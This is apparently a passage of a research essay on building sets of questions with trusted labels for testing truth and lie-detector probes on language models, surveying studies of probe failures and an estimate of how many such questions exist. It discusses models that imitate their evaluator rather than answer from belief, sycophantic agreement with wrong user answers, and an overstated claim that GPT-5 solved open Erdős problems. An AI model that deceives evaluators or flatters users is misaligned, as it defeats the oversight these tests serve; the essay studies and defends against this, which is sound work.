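One conjecture is too few to show whether models' quick guesses are useful in general. A better test would compare many conjectures that turned out false with many that turned out true, matched so that experts had been equally confident in both groups. Without that matching, the model could score well by copying the experts' doubts. If the model gives the false conjecture a lower probability in 70% of false-true pairs, about 32 conjectures of each kind are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test needs only one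 short pass per conjecture, and OpenAI's 372 solved problems would be a natural place to look for suitable ones.

At present, AI companies are in the best position to run these experiments. Their internal models produced the results on ETH, Navier–Stokes and the Erdős conjecture, so outside researchers can't read those models' activations. The published records are also incomplete. For the August work on the zeta function, Anthropic released an agent's messages and notes but left out its private reasoning, giving only the length of each silent interval. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the fourth step on the missing reasoning.

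An open-weight model whose training ended before October 2026 would still work for the test of hunches, because it wouldn't have to be able to prove anything.

### How published answers wear out

A solved problem starts to lose its value as a test question as soon as its solution appears. The community certified the Riemann proof within a day. Within days of the announcement about ETH, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs that specialists could study. From then on, we would expect an informed specialist to answer correctly, and any model trained on the news may have memorized the answer.

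The answer a model predicts for a typical author may change more slowly. Decades of papers treat ETH as a reasonable assumption, and only a few recent ones report its refutation. A model trained in 2027 might therefore know that ETH is false but still predict that most texts on the subject assume it. Such a question could still rule out the answer predicted for a typical author, but not the one predicted for an up-to-date specialist.

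A problem can remain on a list of open problems after it has been solved because the person who maintains the list hasn't seen the solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) explains that the model had found answers that were already online. Anyone who takes questions from such a list should first have a model with search look for earlier answers, including answers under different names or in other fields.

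A solved problem is most useful as a test question before its solution is published. Anthropic's model found the 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October, and the company published it on 27 October. In those eleven days, Anthropic could have asked complexity theorists how likely ETH was to be true and recorded the values of its candidate features before releasing the proof. This would have given it a dated human baseline from leading specialists who could not look up the answer. OpenAI could have done the same with all 372 problems at once. It would have had to ask about unsolved problems too, so that the choice of questions did not reveal which ones its models had solved.

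A long formal proof may still contain fresh questions after its main theorem has become common knowledge. The exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 1.47 million declarations (definitions and intermediate results), including those from Mathlib. Lean has confirmed every intermediate result, and people have probably read very few of the new ones. Most are likely routine or too technical for a model to judge in a single pass, so a researcher would have to test them like any other family of puzzles. False statements would take extra work because changing a number in a true result may leave it true, so each altered version needs its own proof that it is false.

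## Assembling the set, checking it and estimating the supply

The set needs questions from several families, because a signal that tracks whether a calculation is correct would get every arithmetic puzzle right and still be useless on questions about history or medicine. Nothing about a statement except its truth should predict its label either, which is harder to achieve than it looks.

### From answers to balanced statements

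The work goes in this order:

1. Record which model the set is for, when its training ended, and whose predicted answer the set should eliminate (the public's, for example, or specialists'). Remove every question whose answer anyone published before that date.
2. Turn each answer into a true statement and a false one that sounds equally plausible.
3. Balance the statements, so that half are true within each family and each form of wording.
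4. Mix at least three families.
5. Before running any candidate, set aside about a third of the questions as a test part.
6. Run the candidates on the rest, get labels where they disagree, choose one candidate, and score it once on the test part.

Swapping the answers to similar questions is an easy way to write fair false statements. The smaller prime factor of 8633 ends in 9, and that of 3233 (53 × 61) ends in 3. Swapping the endings gives two false statements. Each ending then occurs once in a true statement and once in a false one, so a candidate can't improve its score by favoring 9s.

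Two hundred statements are enough to balance three properties: whether a statement is true, whether most people would accept it, and whether it contains a negation. Each of the eight combinations gets 25 statements. A candidate that tracks popular opinion or negation, or the reverse of either, is then right on exactly half of the statements. Where people have no view, the second property can be whether the model assigns the statement a higher probability as text than its counterpart. Jayabahu also recommends varying which symbol expresses which answer, for example by having "A" mean "true" in half of the prompts and "false" in the other half.

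Selecting questions that people get wrong also selects questions with wrong labels, because a correct answer scored against a wrong label looks like a human mistake. Suppose people are right on 900 of 1,000 questions and 2% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly. People's answers will then differ from the labels on 116 questions, including 98 real mistakes and 18 where the label is wrong. The label error rate rises from 2% in the whole collection to about 16% among the questions the researcher most wants to keep, so those labels need a second, independent check.

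When splitting the set, the researcher should keep all versions of a question in the same part, including its negation, its rewordings and other puzzles from the same template. It also helps to choose the candidate on some families of questions and test it on another. A candidate that is right on 85% of the mathematics questions and 50% of the blog questions probably tracks something specific to mathematics, unless the model can't answer the blog questions at all.

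### Cues in the wording

Even in a well-known, carefully revised question set, the wording of the answers can reveal which ones are correct. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and its current version pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 790 questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple classifier to six features of the answers, such as length, number of negations and amount of hedging. The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly without seeing the questions. Without the count of negations, its accuracy fell to 62.5%.

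The negations arise naturally, because the right reply to a question about a myth is often "No". Any collection of human mistakes therefore tends to have this flaw. Other sets have worse flaws. In HaluEval, a test of invented answers, the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3.

Namjoo and colleagues repair a set with a program that repeatedly fits the classifier and removes the pair that most strongly supports its cues. Once the classifier is close to chance, the program puts back any removed pairs that don't raise its score too much. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the six features gave 52.2% accuracy.

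To see whether the cues had mattered, they trained classifiers on language models' internal representations of the answers in either the full set or the repaired one, then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the cues of a true one. Training on the repaired set instead of the full one raised accuracy from 26.7% to 45.0% with Llama-3.2-3B and from 42.7% to 63.4% with SmolLM2-1.7B. A score well below 50% on such pairs is a clear sign that a classifier has learned the cues. A set that passes this audit may still contain other cues, because the audit covers only six features and ignores the questions.

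The instruction around a statement can also make a probe less reliable. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and fitted a linear probe to the activations. The probe scored 0.815 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they asked whether the same answer was *incorrect*, the same probe scored 0.650. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, negating the question reduced a probe's score to 0.504. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "A" and "B" had little effect.

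The models still had the information. Jang and colleagues ran each input under several instructions, took the differences between the resulting activations, and found the few directions (typically eight) that these differences shared. Removing those directions from the probe brought its score on the negated question back to 0.802, without any labels from that question. Since the damage appeared mainly in late layers, reading an earlier layer may also help. A question set should include negated and reworded versions of each question, because a candidate that fails on them may need this repair before it can be scored fairly against the labels.

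von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for other things that existing probes might track. They built three tests in which truth and some rival property point in opposite directions:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so the false answer becomes the likelier text.
- A character's belief: the model plays someone who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13.
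- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the compliance test. They had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. The exception scored 0.956 on that test but 0.000 on the test of a character's belief. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts plus questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, labelled by what was true. It scored 1.000 on all three tests, and 0.976 at telling true from false answers when the model was playing a character such as a flat-earther.

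Passing a list of known tests is still weak evidence against unknown rival explanations. On Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 on the flat-earther questions, so something the tests didn't cover must have caused the failure.

Some evidence suggests that models represent truth separately from human opinion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fitted one probe to truth and another to whether people of a past era believed a given falsehood. The two probes pointed in almost unrelated directions. According to the paper, however, the truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, so the question set also has to separate truth from coherence and likelihood.

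### What searches find instead of truth

Using labels to reject bad candidates doesn't help find a good one that the search missed. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that a search can easily miss a good candidate. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts and ran several label-free methods on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The methods could tell positive reviews from negative ones without the extra word, but adding it reduced their accuracy to 50%, and they sorted the prompts by the added word instead. Contrast-consistent search sorted them this way perfectly from many of its 50 random starting points.

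Next, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the random word with a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The methods now predicted Alice's opinion. The researchers point out that the methods may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in that sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt.

A subtler version did not state Alice's opinion of the text being classified. The task was to name a text's topic, and the prompt contained examples in which Alice always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answers about companies, although they were accurate on other topics. The other label-free methods mostly gave the correct topic. A probe fitted with labels worked well in every experiment, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to answer correctly.

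A deciding set would have exposed all of these false candidates. "Banana" was independent of the review, so a candidate that tracked it would match half of the labels. The researcher would then know to search again, with the distraction removed or the first direction excluded. Agreement between methods would not have exposed the false candidates, because contrast-consistent search and a much simpler method agreed far more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

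Canavan and colleagues tried more realistic distractions on more methods in February 2026. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, without written reasoning, and compared three kinds of method:

- prompting, including a version that repeatedly feeds the model its own earlier answers as examples;
- label-free probes, and an "easy-to-hard" probe fitted to labelled comparisons of numbers;
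- combinations, such as training one probe on both the label-free loss and the easy labels, or letting 128 or 256 probes vote.

Their first challenge was a feature more prominent than truth. Each item had a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem, and the prompt included a statement that a professor favoured one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than two when the tense was changed. The loss seems to depend on how strongly the model's activations vary with the feature.

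The results for political statements were more worrying. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except voting among probes based on principal components (the directions of greatest variation) produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except the self-feeding prompts produced labels that matched whether the comment was toxic about as well as, or better than, whether it was explicit.

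The second challenge was an unbalanced training set. Anyone searching for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples, and Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of computer commands. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the easy-to-hard probe, which never used the unbalanced data, scored 0.87 at picking out the malicious ones on the larger model. No other result was above 0.75. On the smaller model, the probe scored 0.67, while contrast-consistent search with balanced data scored 0.75.

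On the mathematics problems, label-free probes got significantly worse when every training solution was correct, but they did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. The second result is odd because, when every solution is wrong, each statement ending in "true" is false and each one ending in "false" is true. Subtracting the two averages should therefore remove the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the endings. It apparently doesn't, but it would be risky to rely on that.

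For the third challenge, they mixed the mathematics with political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the value judgements. They measured what share of the variation in the scores came from the mathematics. A method that treated both kinds alike would get 50%. No method without full labels reached 60%, even though some ranked the mathematics solutions well, with scores above 0.8. A deciding set should include a few such unanswerable statements, without labels, as a check on Burns's idea of choosing the confident candidate. If a candidate is confident about these too, its confidence elsewhere is weak evidence for choosing it.

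Combining methods sometimes worked better than using any of them alone, and the voting probes resisted some distracting features, as on the political statements. But no combination was reliable on any of the three challenges. Scaling the probes to give each equal weight made the votes worse when the prompt included a professor's opinion.

Canavan and colleagues worry most that a label-free method could fail without anyone noticing, because such a method is most useful where nobody has labels. Trusted labels reduce that danger only if the set resembles the questions people want answered. If the goal is to find rare malicious code, the set should include rare, confirmed cases that people missed, as well as balanced puzzles.

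### What correct labels cannot exclude

Even if every label is right and every cue is balanced, the theorem of Friedl and colleagues still applies when the labels are used to train a model to be honest. The training may produce a system that imitates the evaluator, as long as the evaluator would err somewhere outside training. The proof relies on the fact that "answer honestly" and "answer as the evaluator would" have exactly the same best strategies in every training situation, so a method that treats equally capable systems alike does not favor the honest one.

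Access to activations might relax the assumption of indifference. If developers can see that one system answers from its belief and another from a prediction of the evaluator, they no longer have to be indifferent between them. They need to know which internal signal is which, and they can learn this from deciding questions, because a program or a proof checker judges the answers instead of the fallible evaluator.

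But the evaluator in the theorem needn't be human, and a system that predicts the checker's output also passes every one of these labels.

The theorem also assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If the model's concepts are very different from the developers', it might have no belief that corresponds to the question, and then no set of labels could pick one out.

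In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to make a model's imitation of its evaluator useful. During training, each example comes with a description of the evaluator's faults. Afterwards, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any described in training. If the model has learned how answers depend on the evaluator, it may generalize to an evaluator without faults.

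They tested this in August on one-digit sums. Qwen2.5-7B had to judge whether a user's answer was right, and the reward for wrongly agreeing with the user depended on how "suggestible" the evaluator was. All the training evaluators were at least somewhat suggestible. When the prompt described one who wasn't suggestible at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training on the same rewards. With the descriptions shuffled, it accepted 47.6%, so the extra text alone made no difference. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs. The model learned to follow the description in six of them and kept agreeing with the user in the other three.

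In a second experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant and then asked it for unbiased ones. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without the labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

These are small experiments on tasks that people can check. A set of deciding questions would be a much better test, because it would show whether the model's idea of a perfect evaluator is any good where real evaluators fail. It could also expose runs like the three failures, which can't be seen in the average result.

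### How many deciding questions there are

Nobody appears to have published a count of the questions that models can answer and people can't, so we have to estimate the supply. The estimate for each family is the number of questions available, multiplied by the share with sound labels, the share the model answers correctly, and the share on which the predicted human answer is wrong. If people are undecided, their answer counts as right half the time.

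Most of the accuracies come from the experiments described earlier. The numbers of questions are guesses at what one team could collect in a few months, except for the 372 problems that OpenAI's system solved. An asterisk marks the other guesses.

| Family | Questions (range) | Sound labels | Model right, single pass | Model right, reasoned | People right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems with new numbers | 10,000 (2,000–50,000) | 98%* | 88.5% | 99%* | 50%* |
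| Puzzles too long to do by hand | 10,000 (2,000–50,000) | 100% | 50%* | 100%* | 50%* |
| Who wrote a blog post | 1,000 (500–2,000) | 97%* | 80% | 80%* | 60% |
| Altered research abstracts | 500 (200–1,000) | 98%* | 81% | 81%* | 63% |
| Results of AI experiments | 1,000 (300–3,000) | 97%* | 75%* | 82% | 60%* |
| Forecasts from databases | 5,000 (1,000–10,000) | 99%* | 60%* | 70%* | 55%* |
| Research problems AI has solved | 372 | 80%* | unknown | 100% | 85%* |

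For the blog posts, for example, 1,000 × 0.97 × 0.8 × 0.4 gives about 310.

The low end of each range below uses the smaller collection, lowers the model's accuracy by eight points and raises people's by eight. The high end does the reverse, but keeps people's accuracy at 50% or above. A family counts as zero if the model is no more accurate than people, because the model's correct answers are then not evidence of an advantage. The last column applies the earlier formula to the central single-pass figures.

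| Family | Whose answer it rules out | Single pass | After reasoning | Random labels needed, single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems with new numbers | someone answering at sight | 4,300 (660–24,000) | 4,900 (750–25,000) | 13 |
| Puzzles too long to do by hand | anyone without a computer | none | 5,000 (770–25,000) | never |
| Who wrote a blog post | experienced readers | 310 (110–820) | 310 (110–820) | 54 |
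| Altered research abstracts | specialists | 150 (40–390) | 150 (40–390) | 64 |
| Results of AI experiments | specialists | 290 (0–1,200) | 320 (70–1,300) | about 100 |
| Forecasts from databases | the public | 1,300 (0–3,400) | 1,600 (0–3,900) | about 1,050 |
| Research problems AI has solved | specialists | 9 (0–45) | 45 (15–90) | unknown |

The last row needed a different calculation, because a model that learned mathematics from mathematicians will share many of their expectations. The calculation assumes that experts were wrong or undecided on 15% of the solved problems (5–30%). The single-pass figure also assumes that the model already favored the correct answer on 20% of those (0–50%). Nobody has measured either share. The row applies only to models whose training ended before the solutions appeared.

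The counts after reasoning are all upper limits, because they use the human answer predicted before the model wrote anything. If that prediction changes once the text contains a convincing solution, the counts fall to zero. This affects the long puzzles most, since a single pass yields none of them, and it could remove nearly all the open problems.

A raw count of questions can be misleading. The forecasting row has over four times as many single-pass questions as the blog posts, but the model's assumed lead over the public is only five points, so a random sample would need about 1,050 labels. The competition problems would need only 13 labels, but their supply is less varied than the count suggests. It assumes 1,000 templates with ten versions each, and a model that can solve one version can usually solve the others.

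There are therefore enough questions to eliminate the answer of someone who responds at sight. For specialists, the central single-pass estimates add up to about 450 questions, but the true number could be anywhere from 40 to 1,600. A supply of 450 is enough to choose a candidate and test it separately, provided few questions are wasted. Nearly all of these questions would come from two families, both about research results, so a candidate could pass by tracking something specific to that subject.

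The easiest way to narrow the estimate would be to test specialists on a few hundred of the AI experiments and test a model on the same ones in a single pass. The results would replace the guesses that now put the estimate anywhere from zero to 1,200 questions. The intermediate results in the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis might add another large family of questions, but we can't estimate how many until someone tests a sample.

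The two columns will probably grow at different rates. An earlier study found that the length of software task a model can do with reasoning doubled every 182 days. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning doubled about half as fast. Most of the progress since GPT-4 had come from written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra has since broken that pattern, at least on competition problems, where the single-pass horizon grew about sevenfold in less than a year. If later models keep that pace, questions that now need written reasoning will move into the single-pass column, where a probe can use them without the model's own argument in the text.
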